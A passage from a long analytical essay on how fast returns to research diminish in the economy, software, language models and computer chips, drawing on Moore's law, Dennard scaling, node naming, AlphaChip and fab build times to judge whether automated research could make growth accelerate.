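For chip technology, Forethought starts from an r of about 5, the same number Davidson and colleagues use. This counts every input to chip research, including equipment. If human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, r falls to about 3 for that part. Forethought roughly doubles this to about 6, because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI systems. It then lowers r to about 4 because the easiest improvements will already be gone, and makes a further unspecified reduction because experts think the present way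 of making chips is approaching fundamental limits. After these adjustments, r is still "comfortably above 1", but the probability is only 65%.

If r_H is exactly 5, AI would need to do only a fifth of chip research for a blow-up. Someone who trusted this value would put the probability of a blow-up close to 100%. Forethought's first adjustment alone, which lowers r_H to 3, raises the threshold from 13% to 18% for uniform automation and from 20% to 33% for chip research alone.

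Chip production gets the highest probability because the argument for it doesn't depend on a high estimate of r. As in the earlier models, full automation of production already gives exponential growth, and growth accelerates if the robots also improve their own technology, even slightly. The main threat is that natural resources become harder to extract as production expands. Forethought replies that innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

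To combine loops, Forethought adds up their values of r, as the condition does when every f is 1. A combination can therefore pass the threshold even if none of its parts does. Forethought puts the probability of this threshold being passed at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% with chip production included. These figures are lower than the chance that at least one loop would be strong enough by itself if the three were independent, which would be 83% and 97%, even though adding the values of r should make the combined probabilities high.

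The loops aren't independent because they can fail for the same reasons. If extra computing power stops producing more capable AI, both chip loops become weaker. If human researchers are already close to limits that more intelligence can't remove, all three loops do. Forethought concludes that very fast acceleration and no acceleration are both more plausible than they would be if the loops were independent. Its percentages leave out regulation, cultural resistance and any deliberate decision to slow down, so it considers the overall probability of acceleration to be lower than they imply.

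## How quickly returns to software and general research diminish

The thresholds in the four-sector model depend heavily on r, which was 0.32 for general research and about 1 for software. Economists can't observe r directly, so they infer it from how fast a technology has improved and how fast the effort to improve it has grown.

### Measuring r from two growth rates

On a balanced growth path, as the first section showed, technology grows r times as fast as research effort. This means that

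r = (growth rate of technology) / (growth rate of research effort).

If technology improves by 2% a year while research effort grows by 5% a year, r is 0.4. Missing half of the researchers doesn't change this estimate, as long as the missing half grows at the same rate as the rest. But an error in either growth rate does. If effort grew by 4% a year instead, r would be 0.5. If effort grew by 5% but technology improved by 3%, r would be 0.6.

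The ratio is also wrong when the growth rate of technology, g, is changing. It overstates r when progress is slowing, because research effort is growing too slowly to sustain the current rate, and understates r when progress is speeding up. After a disturbance, the gap between the growth rate and its balanced path has a half-life of about 0.7/(βg) years. For an economy with β at 3 and growth of 1.5% a year, the half-life is about 15 years, so a record of several decades is long enough. For software whose efficiency triples each year, it is 15 months if β is 0.5 but more than 12 years if β is 0.05. Most records of AI software progress cover only about a decade.

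### The American economy since the 1930s

The value of 0.32 comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured technology by total factor productivity, the output per unit of combined capital and labour, which grew by about 1.5% a year on average. They measured research effort by American investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. They divided this investment by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to convert dollars into the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Otherwise, a rise in researchers' pay would look like a rise in research.

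In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. Productivity growth fell by a little less than half over the same period, so growth per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 41. To keep growth constant, the United States would have had to double its research effort every 13 years.

Dividing 1.5 by 4.3 gives an r of 0.35. This is somewhat too high because productivity growth was slowing. The working paper accounts for the slowdown and estimates a β of 3.4 with λ set to 1, which gives an r of 0.29. In the published version, β is 3.1 and r is 0.32.

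The choice of λ hardly affects these results. When Bloom and colleagues repeat the calculation with λ at 0.75, β falls to about 2.6, but r stays at about 0.29.

The same method gives very different results in narrower fields. In the table, r is one divided by the working paper's β. The crop ranges cover two versions of each estimate, and the firm ranges cover four measures of a firm's growth.

| Field | β | r |
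|---|---|---|
| Corn | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Wheat | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Soybeans | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Whole economy | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Cotton | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4, or no diminishing returns |
| Individual American firms | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.56 to 1.1 |

The figures for firms are the least informative about technology, because a firm can raise its sales by taking customers from a rival. For computer chips, the subject of the next section, r is about 5. The estimates vary so widely that one field's estimate is a poor guide to another's.

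### Objections to the economy-wide estimate

The largest objection is that dividing spending by an average wage assumes each additional researcher is as good as the existing ones. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of about 0.6, mentioned earlier, allows for a fall in average ability as the research workforce grew. It implies that effective research effort has grown only about half as fast as measured effort.

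It is also unclear whose research to count. American productivity benefits from foreign discoveries, and spending on films probably adds nothing to it. Bloom and colleagues reply that reasonable changes to the data would not alter their basic point. A 23-fold rise in effort does leave a lot of room for error in the claim that research productivity has fallen, but their reply is less convincing for the size of r. If the relevant effort had grown by 3% a year instead of 4.3%, the simple ratio would be 0.5 instead of 0.35. If foreign research grew faster than American research, the true r is lower than the estimate.

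Spillovers are a bigger problem for estimates of single fields. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) quote Bloom and colleagues' explanation for abandoning a study of the price of light. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all made light cheaper, and the team couldn't construct a research series that covered all of the relevant work. If a fast-growing source of outside ideas is left out, its effects are attributed to the field's own researchers, and the estimate of r is too high.

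Economists measure productivity growth as the output growth that capital and labour don't explain, so it includes gains from moving people and money to more productive uses as well as gains from technology. Erdil and colleagues point out that removing the reallocation gains leaves less growth to attribute to ideas, which lowers the estimate of r.

Another objection is that the numbers are right but harder technical problems don't fully explain them. Established firms may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, or cuts in basic research may have made applied research less productive. Bloom and colleagues mention both possibilities. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If any of these explanations is right, technical problems are getting harder more slowly than an r of 0.32 implies. Automating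 research would then help more than the estimate suggests, but only if automated firms avoided the same commercial obstacles.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentage growth is still the right benchmark for finite-time blow-up, because the condition concerns whether the growth rate rises or falls.

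Given these objections, r for the whole economy could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.6, but none of them comes close to raising it above 1.

### Chess engines and other software

Software is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can measure progress by running old and new programs on the same task. Erdil and colleagues did this with Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that volunteers have updated frequently. They tracked how much the computing power it needed to play at a given level fell between 2013 and 2024.

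Efficiency drifts upwards with small fluctuations, then jumps in 2020, when the developers added neural networks. A simple ratio of growth rates doesn't account for this randomness, so Erdil and colleagues built it into the idea production function and looked for the values of λ and β that make the observed data most likely. Where data were scarce, they combined them with prior assumptions about plausible values.

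Estimates of r also depend on what counts as research effort, which a better statistical method can't settle. One could count only the people who work on leading chess engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in the input lowers the estimate of r. The 2020 jump also relied on methods developed elsewhere in machine learning. Erdil and colleagues say that often no measure of effort explains the data significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress.

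Forethought lists the central estimates of r that Epoch AI obtained for five kinds of software.

| Software | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

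For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile interval is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch found that the computing power needed for training halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and measured effort by the number of researchers in the field.

Forethought adds a cruder estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year, which would make r about 4. However, few programmers work on new algorithms, and Forethought recommends treating this estimate with especially great caution.

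### Language models

For language models, algorithmic efficiency is usually measured as a residual, like total factor productivity. Researchers estimate how much a system should have improved from extra computing power alone and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Researchers can also fix a target and measure how quickly developers can reach it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

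They also collect broader estimates. In 2024, Ho and colleagues found that efficiency in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, roughly triples each year. For the whole process of building a model, Whitfill and colleagues estimated in 2025 that efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, and Ho estimated in 2026 that it grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that the pretraining rate depends on model size, ranging from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to 2.5-fold for the largest.

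The other term in the ratio is research effort. Each year, staff numbers at leading AI developers have grown two- to threefold, and the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. The table shows the r that each combination implies, using logarithms to convert yearly multiples into growth rates.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
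|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small runs) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest runs) | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Published measurements support values of r from below 0.4 to above 3. Cunningham and colleagues choose threefold progress and threefold growth in effort, which makes r exactly 1. They measure growth in effort as a weighted average of growth in researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that help with research. Each input's weight should be its share of spending, but developers don't publish those shares, so the threefold figure for effort is a rough assumption.

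Forethought argues that counting gains from fine-tuning and from tools built around a model, in addition to gains in training efficiency, could double r, and that counting new capabilities that efficiency measures miss could double it again. Its best guess is therefore 1 to 4. These increases are justified only if research effort on the added improvements grew no faster than the effort already counted. Forethought then lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which computing power is fixed.

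### Why estimates around 1 can't settle the question

Suppose AI takes over all software research while efficiency is tripling each year, and λ is 0.5. Leaving aside any initial jump in research effort, different values of r within Epoch's interval for image recognition lead to very different outcomes.

| r | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | growth rate halves in 7.3 years |
| 1.0 | efficiency keeps tripling each year |
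| 1.4 | blow-up after 6.4 years |
| 2.4 | blow-up after 3.1 years |

Whether the interval favours blow-up depends on whether r is corrected for fixed computing power. Without the correction, the interval's three numbers fit a distribution that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, with about 84% of the probability above 1, which favours blow-up. Applying Forethought's correction, which halves r, moves the central estimate to 0.7 and leaves only about 14% above 1. The correction rests on a judgement about what caused past progress, and that judgement affects the result more than the statistical uncertainty in the estimate does.

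Averaging across several kinds of software doesn't solve this problem, because if growing computing power inflated the estimate for image recognition, it probably inflated the others too. Most of the data also concern the computing power needed to train AI systems, whereas the feedback loop depends on reducing the computing power needed to run them, so that the same chips can do more research.

### Progress from researchers or from computing power

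A developer with more chips can run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to the chips. Suppose, for example, that each year efficiency triples, staff numbers double and computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold. If the whole efficiency gain is attributed to researchers, r is 1.6.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. If researchers likewise account for a third of research input and experiments for the rest, total effort grows about 2.8-fold a year and r is 1.07. But if the number of useful experiments is fixed, adding researchers provides only a third of that return, or 0.36.

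Forethought replies that better algorithms make each experiment need less computing power, so the number of experiments can rise even if the number of chips doesn't. If the number of experiments rises in proportion to efficiency, the full 1.07 applies. If useful experiments must always be as large as the chips allow, the relevant figure is 0.36. As evidence that small experiments can be useful, Forethought cites OpenAI's prediction of some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But predicting how a known design will perform is easier than discovering a new one, so this evidence supports only part of the argument.

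The results of Gundlach and colleagues raise a related problem. The usual method assumes that capability depends on A × T, where T is the computing power used for training, so a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence against this assumption conclusive. To show what could follow, they describe an extreme alternative in which capability depends on

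min(A, T) × T.

If A is 10 and T is 100, raising A to 100 makes capability ten times as high, but raising it further to 1,000 has no effect until T also increases. In that case, past data would show rapid algorithmic progress as long as developers kept buying chips. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would still soon run out of useful improvements, regardless of the measured r.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less pessimistic reading of the slow progress measured at small scale. Developers may have looked for algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more computing power every year. The slow progress would then partly reflect a lack of interest in small-scale methods. If chips became scarce, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.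 Existing data aren't enough to tell which reading is right, because no leading developer has spent years doing research with a constant supply of chips.

### Using past values of r for automated research

Even a perfect estimate of past returns would have to hold far outside the range of the data. American productivity rose only about 3.5-fold over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied. Kremer's calibration, which uses a much longer history, has an r of 2, about six times the value from Bloom and colleagues. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap does not support the idea that r is the same in every era.

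Language models have covered a much wider range of efficiency. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a rise of about 90,000-fold in eleven years. But their 95% interval for the doubling time is 5 to 14 months, so with research effort tripling each year, the average r over this range could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1.5. An average also can't show whether r was already falling by the end of the period.

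Automated researchers may also have a different r from human ones. Running many copies of the best system would raise r, but identical copies could make the same mistakes and pursue the same ideas. In an early test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Their gains came cheaply at first but nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than human contributors' gains did. That result comes from a single run on one task, and it shows the returns to spending more on a given system, whereas the feedback loop would keep replacing the system with a better one.

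Eventually r has to fall, because a fixed number of chips can't support unlimited capability. Forethought argues that this limit is probably far above the first systems able to automate AI research, since there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to the maximum. It also argues that the earlier such systems arrive, the more easy improvements will remain. But r can drop below 1 long before software reaches its physical limit, and from then on software progress would slow unless chips or investment grew enough to compensate.

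## What chip process nodes show about returns to research

The low blow-up thresholds in the four-sector model, such as 20% of tasks in chip research alone, depend mostly on an r of about 5 for computer chips. That estimate is based on Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and on what companies spent to keep it going.

### What Moore counted

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires between them. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, considered how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and the package. But larger circuits are more likely to contain a defect, and beyond some number of components the wasted chips raise the cost per component. In 1965 that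 cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected this number to double every year, reaching 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this forecast on a line through five data points.

Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into its sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines allowed about 32 times as many components in the same area, which together account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuits and devices, which wasted less of the surface on wiring and on gaps between components.

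He thought that cleverness could contribute only one more factor of four, so he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His figures support this, because 640-fold growth in 16 years is a doubling every 1.7 years. Cleverness had been the largest source of progress and was close to running out, while the other two sources had decades left. A smooth exponential can hide such changes, and a single value of r averages over them.

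### Where the estimate of 5 comes from

Doubling every two years means growing 35% a year with continuous compounding, or 41% from one year to the next. Bloom and colleagues assumed that this rate had held since 1971 and did not estimate it separately for each period. They noted that any recent slowdown would strengthen their finding that research productivity had fallen. But a slowdown would also lower r.

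"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on chips the same way it does for the whole economy, using the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. By this measure, effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year. With λ set to 1, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, and r, which equals λ/β, is about 5.

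Many of these companies also did research unrelated to Moore's law, so Bloom and colleagues tried several ways of counting research. The last column of the table shows 35% divided by each growth rate.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Weighted by each firm's share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
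| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| All research by chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel figure is a poor guide to the industry, because in 1971 Intel was a new company with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. In the other rows, r ranges from 4.6 to 7.3. Assuming steady 35% growth, r is therefore high under more than one way of counting research.

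### Rising effort and high returns in the same data

Bloom and colleagues present Moore's law as a leading example of ideas getting harder to find, since doubling the transistor count takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. Yet by the same numbers, returns to research are higher for chips than in any other field they studied.

Both statements are true because chips improved so much. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors per chip rose about 3 million-fold, while research productivity, the growth rate per unit of research effort, fell 18-fold. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity fell 41-fold while technology improved only about 3.5-fold. β measures the fall in research productivity relative to the improvement in technology, so it is small for chips and large for the economy. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* argues for the same reason that the result should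 not be treated as surprising. It compares a 25-fold rise in researchers, the figure in an early draft, with a 32-million-fold rise in density.

Researchers have become far more productive in absolute terms. Per unit of research effort, the industry added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971.

The high returns may also explain why research effort grew so fast. Bloom and colleagues suggest that because chips are useful in so many industries, demand for better ones made it worthwhile to keep expanding research even as each doubling became more expensive. On this account, research productivity fell quickly because the field was advancing quickly.

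### Transistors per chip and computing power per dollar

In the four-sector model, chip technology is the computing power that a dollar buys, whereas Moore's law describes the number of transistors per chip. The choice of unit affects r because r is a ratio of percentages. If transistor density grows by 35% a year, feature length shrinks at only half that rate, so the same research history gives an r of 5 for density and 2.5 for length.

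Larger chips are one source of error, because they hold more transistors but also use more silicon. In Moore's breakdown, chip area accounted for 27% of the growth up to 1975, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that share held until 2014, r for density alone would be 3.7.

Speed once pushed the other way. In 1965 Moore had already noticed that smaller circuits could run faster without using more power per unit of area, and Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out the rule in 1974. Suppose that every length in a transistor, and the voltage, shrinks by a factor of k. The transistor's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, falls by a factor of k, and it can switch k times as fast. Its power use is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × speed, so it changes by

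(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k².

The transistor's area also falls by a factor of k², so heat per square millimetre stays the same. With k at 1.4, a new generation had twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, so switching operations per second rose 2.8-fold.

Dennard scaling ended around 2005 because lower voltages let too much current leak through transistors that are switched off. If the voltage stays fixed while transistors shrink and speed up as before, heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Chipmakers therefore largely stopped raising clock speeds and put more processors on each chip.

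While Dennard scaling lasted, switching operations grew by about 52% a year, which would make r about 7.6 if research effort grew by 6.8% a year. Without gains in speed, the same growth in effort gives an r of 5.1, even if Moore's law continues on schedule. The useful return to research therefore fell by a third when Dennard scaling ended, although a plot of transistor counts shows no break at that point.

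### Process nodes and what their names hide

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, with its own equipment, materials and rules for the minimum size and spacing of features. Chipmakers name nodes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* explains that the number once referred to the length of the gate, the part of a transistor that controls the current.

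EDACafe (2020) gives a more complicated history, based on an industry roadmap published that year. From 1992, the roadmap named nodes by the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring wires in the tightest metal layer and was then close to the gate length. Later in the 1990s, companies began to average the half-pitch with the gate length to get smaller numbers for marketing. Some then used the gate length alone. By 2011, the names no longer matched any of these dimensions. *The Node Is Nonsense* reports that Intel's 22-nanometre node had gates 26 nanometres long and a half-pitch of 40 nanometres.

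Chip companies sometimes gave a new process a smaller node number with little or no gain in density, according to *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, an Intel article on TelecomTV. Intel had an interest in criticising its rivals' labels, and in 2021 it renamed a version of its own 10-nanometre process "Intel 7".

A better measure of density is the gate pitch (the distance from one gate to the next) multiplied by the metal pitch (the distance from one wire to the next). The smaller this area, the more transistors fit on a chip. The table uses the industry roadmap's 2021 projections, as listed in *2 nm process*, to compare the densities these pitches imply with those that would follow if the node labels were real lengths.

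| Label | Year | Gate pitch × metal pitch | Density from pitches | Density if labels were lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 2018 | 60 × 40 nm | 1 | 1 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 51 × 30 nm | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 48 × 24 nm | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 45 × 20 nm | 2.7 | 12 |
| 1 nm | 2027 | 42 × 16 nm | 3.6 | 49 |

Between 2018 and 2025 the labels imply density growth of 36% a year, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. The pitches imply 14%.

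Actual chips seem to be somewhat behind these projections. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports figures from imec, a Belgian chip research centre. Imec puts the gate pitch of today's 2-nanometre class at about 48 nanometres, and Intel's newest process, 18A, has a pitch of 50. Imec also gives the height of a standard cell, a small block of transistors that designers use to build circuits, as 132 nanometres, or six wires at 22 nanometres per wire. Based on these dimensions, density has grown by about 12% a year since 2018.

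Designers can also make a cell shorter by using fewer wires, which is why Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* lists cell height among the measurements that matter. The product of two pitches misses such gains, so 14% could be a little low, but it would take a lot of them to get back to 35%.

### Delays, new machines and costs

New chip generations used to arrive about every two years, but Tom's Hardware reports that they now take about three, with small improvements each year in between. At 14% growth a year, density rises 1.5-fold in three years instead of doubling.

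The best-known delay was to Intel's 10-nanometre process. Intel introduced its 14-nanometre process in 2014 and planned to introduce the 10-nanometre one about two years later, but it didn't ship 10-nanometre chips in volume until 2019. It had aimed for 2.7 times the density in one step, which over five years is growth of 20% a year. The delay was partly specific to Intel, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC brought a process of similar density into production in 2018. Intel's overambitious design is therefore not a reason to lower r for the whole industry.

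Much of the difficulty came from lithography, the use of light to print patterns on silicon. For years the most advanced machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and manufacturers printed finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can often print such patterns in one exposure. Work on EUV began in the 1980s, but manufacturers did not use it in volume production until around 2019.

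A three-decade lag is a problem for any estimate that divides this year's progress by this year's growth in effort. Part of the increase in transistor density since 2019 came from research done in the 1990s. If that research had stopped early, measured returns would have risen for a while, and the lost progress would have appeared only years later.

Cost matters more to the growth model than density does, but the evidence on cost is less consistent. Processed silicon has become much more expensive with each recent node, and if its price rises as fast as density, transistors don't get cheaper. Some industry estimates show almost no fall in cost per transistor since the 28-nanometre node of about 2011. But computing power per dollar can rise even when transistors don't get cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that the performance of graphics processors per dollar doubled about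 every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, a growth rate of 28% a year. Most of that period came after the end of Dennard scaling.

Some of the later gains in AI chips have come from calculating with shorter numbers, first 16 bits instead of 32, then 8, then 4. Like the cleverness in Moore's 1975 breakdown, this made a large contribution but has an obvious limit.

### Whether 5 still holds

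Estimating the current value of r requires recent growth rates for both technology and research effort, but the effort series from Bloom and colleagues ends in 2014. If effort has kept growing by 6.8% a year, density growth of 14% a year gives an r of 2.1. Using their other industry-wide measures of effort, r would be between 1.8 and 2.9. Price-performance growth of 28% a year gives an r of 4.1 if effort grows by 6.8%.

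The first of these figures is probably too high for density, because the simple ratio overstates r while progress is slowing. In the idea production function, with λ at 1, the proportional change in the growth rate equals the growth of effort minus β times the growth of technology. Suppose that growth fell steadily from 35% to 14% over ten years, while effort rose by 6.8% a year. On a logarithmic scale, effort rose by 0.68, the growth rate fell by 0.92 and technology rose by 2.45. Then

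β = (0.68 + 0.92)/2.45 = 0.65,

and r is about 1.5. The result is nearly the same if growth started from 26%, the rate left after removing the contribution of larger chips. The ten-year period is an assumption, so this is an illustration of how much a slowdown matters and not an estimate.

If r is 1.5, AI would have to take over 67% of chip research to cause a blow-up by automating that sector alone, or 25% of tasks if it automated all four sectors equally. If r is 4.1, the shares are 24% and 15%. The estimate of 5 covers a period that included Dennard scaling and is based on the assumption that Moore's law never slowed, and no evidence since 2018 supports using it unchanged. A range of about 1.5 to 4 fits the recent evidence better. Fully automated chip research would still accelerate anywhere in that range, because r would be above 1.

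### Chips have already helped to design chips

Chip research has used computers, and therefore chips, for decades. In 1965 Moore suggested that "newly devised design automation procedures" might turn a logic diagram into a working circuit. Electronic design automation (EDA), the software that does this, spread through the industry in the 1980s. EDA programs convert a description of a circuit into transistors and wires, arrange them on the chip and check the result. In the early 1970s engineers did much of this by hand, which would be impossible for a chip with billions of transistors.

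If r was 5 and computers took over more than a fifth of chip research, Moore's law should have accelerated. The calculation below applies the growth model to this history and is not a published result. Let λ be 1 and β be 0.2, and let the human research staff grow by 6.8% a year. Transistor counts start out growing at 35%. Computers then take over a share f of research tasks, and the amount of work they do grows in proportion to the transistor count. If g is the growth rate of the transistor count, g itself grows at the rate

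(1 − f) × 6.8% + (f − 0.2) × g.

| Share of chip research automated | Yearly growth in transistor count after 30 years |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold |
| 10% | 1.7-fold |
| 20% | 6-fold |
| 30% | blow-up after 18 years |

If computers had taken over 30% of chip research in 1985, the model would have blown up in 2003. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, r is still 5, but the model runs half as fast and the blow-up moves to 2021. No blow-up occurred on either date, and even the modest acceleration in the second row is hard to find in the record.

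One reply is that EDA never automated anything like 20% of chip research in the model's sense, which requires that adding computing power gets more of a task done. Running a layout program on ten times as many computers achieves little if engineers still have to decide what to lay out. EDA also mainly helps with design, whereas density depends on new materials, machines and transistor structures, which researchers have to build and test. This reply is convincing, but it makes the 20% threshold much harder to reach than it sounds, because software could do nearly all the visible work of laying out a chip and still count as automating only a few per cent of chip research.

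New tasks also replaced the ones that computers took over. A chip with a billion transistors needs testing, power management and corrections for optical distortion on a scale that didn't exist in 1971, and people took on many of these tasks. The automated share of the work may therefore have stayed low even as computers took over more of it. If so, AI that could do 20% of today's chip research might also end up doing a smaller share as new problems appear. Unlike EDA programs, a system general enough to learn new tasks as they arise would not have this limitation.

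The remaining reply is that r may be too high. Bloom and colleagues divided all research spending by wages, so they counted a dollar spent on computers as the same amount of effort each year, even though it bought far more computing over time. If computers did a constant share f of the research, and computing per dollar improved by 35% a year, true effort grew by 6.8% + 35% × f a year. If f is 20%, effort grew by 13.8% a year, and r is only 2.5. Blow-up then requires automating 39% of research in total. Since computers already do 20% in this case, AI would have to take over about 24% of the tasks people still do, which is not far from the original threshold.

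So past automation could mean that r is half as large as it seems, without much changing how many human tasks AI must take over. This holds only if computers' share was constant. If that share rose as electronic design automation (EDA) spread, growth should still have accelerated, unless research was getting harder at the same time or people kept finding new tasks.

Chipmakers have since automated much of the work their engineers did in 1971, and the growth rate didn't rise. This is evidence against applying the 20% threshold to a fixed list of tasks, but it doesn't refute the threshold itself.

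### AlphaChip and AI in chip design

AI now does some of the design work that older EDA programs left to people. The best-known case is AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* in 2021. It arranges large blocks of circuitry, such as memory, on a chip. It places one block at a time and learns by trial and error from a score based on wire length and crowding. The team reported that in under six hours it matched or beat human experts, who could take months to do the same task. Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips.

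Other researchers disputed the comparison. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tested a reconstruction of the method and found that older optimisation techniques and a commercial program generally did as well as it or better. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued that the original paper left out information needed to reproduce its results. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied that the San Diego group had not first trained the system on other chips, which the original method required, and had used much less computing power. *Nature* reviewed the paper and added information in 2024 but did not retract it.

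Google's use of AlphaChip in its own products is good evidence that it works well enough to be useful. It doesn't show that AlphaChip is better than the best alternatives, because outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's private designs. The argument about training also matters for the growth model, because if AlphaChip improves with more practice and computing power, as its developers claim, it comes closer than a conventional program to automating its task in the model's sense.

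Arranging blocks is a small task, however. If it made up 1% of chip research, fully automating it would add 0.05 to the loop strength at an r of 5, and 0.015 at an r of 1.5. Synopsys and Cadence, the largest EDA companies, also sell programs that use machine learning to search for better design settings. Faster design can bring a new chip to market sooner and help it make better use of its transistors, but it doesn't make the transistors smaller. There seems to be no public measurement of how much chip research AI now does, and the companies mostly report time saved on particular steps, which isn't enough to calculate f_H.

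## How fast chip factories can be built and paid for

A better chip design is of no use until factories produce it in quantity. Better AI software can run on existing chips, but the amount of work it does still depends on how many chips there are. The growth models cover chip production only briefly. The last section's range for r, about 1.5 to 4, measures how much research improves chips, not how soon the improved chips arrive.

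### One round of the loop

Suppose a chip manufacturer earns more because AI developers want more chips. It builds a new factory, called a fab, installs the tools, and refines the process until most of the chips work. The chips go into data centres and run more AI systems, whose work brings in the revenue for the next fab. The generation time of this loop is the time one full cycle takes.

SemiWiki reports that C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, said a chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". He was answering an analyst's question about Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build.

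TSMC's second fab in Arizona is taking longer. TSMC announced in December 2022 that construction had begun, and it finished the building in April 2025, according to the Arizona Technology Council. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*, builders next fit lifts and ventilation, then check that temperature, pressure and humidity stay stable, and only then move in the tools. By October 2026 the tools were going in, and 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

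| Step | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Building | December 2022 to April 2025 | 28 months |
| Fitting out and air checks | April 2025 to mid-2026 | about 15 months |
| Installing tools and qualifying the process | mid-2026 to third quarter of 2027 | about 12 months |
| Ramp to full output (Wei's general figure) | from third quarter of 2027 | 12 to 24 months |

That makes about six years from the start of construction to full output. In Taiwan the same company expects to be much faster. In October 2026 it announced another fab in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. A manager at Exyte, a company that builds fabs, gave similar figures in a talk that Semiconductor Digest describes: about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan, against an average of 34 months in Europe and 38 in the United States, from permits and design to the first wafers.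 (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a fab makes chips.)

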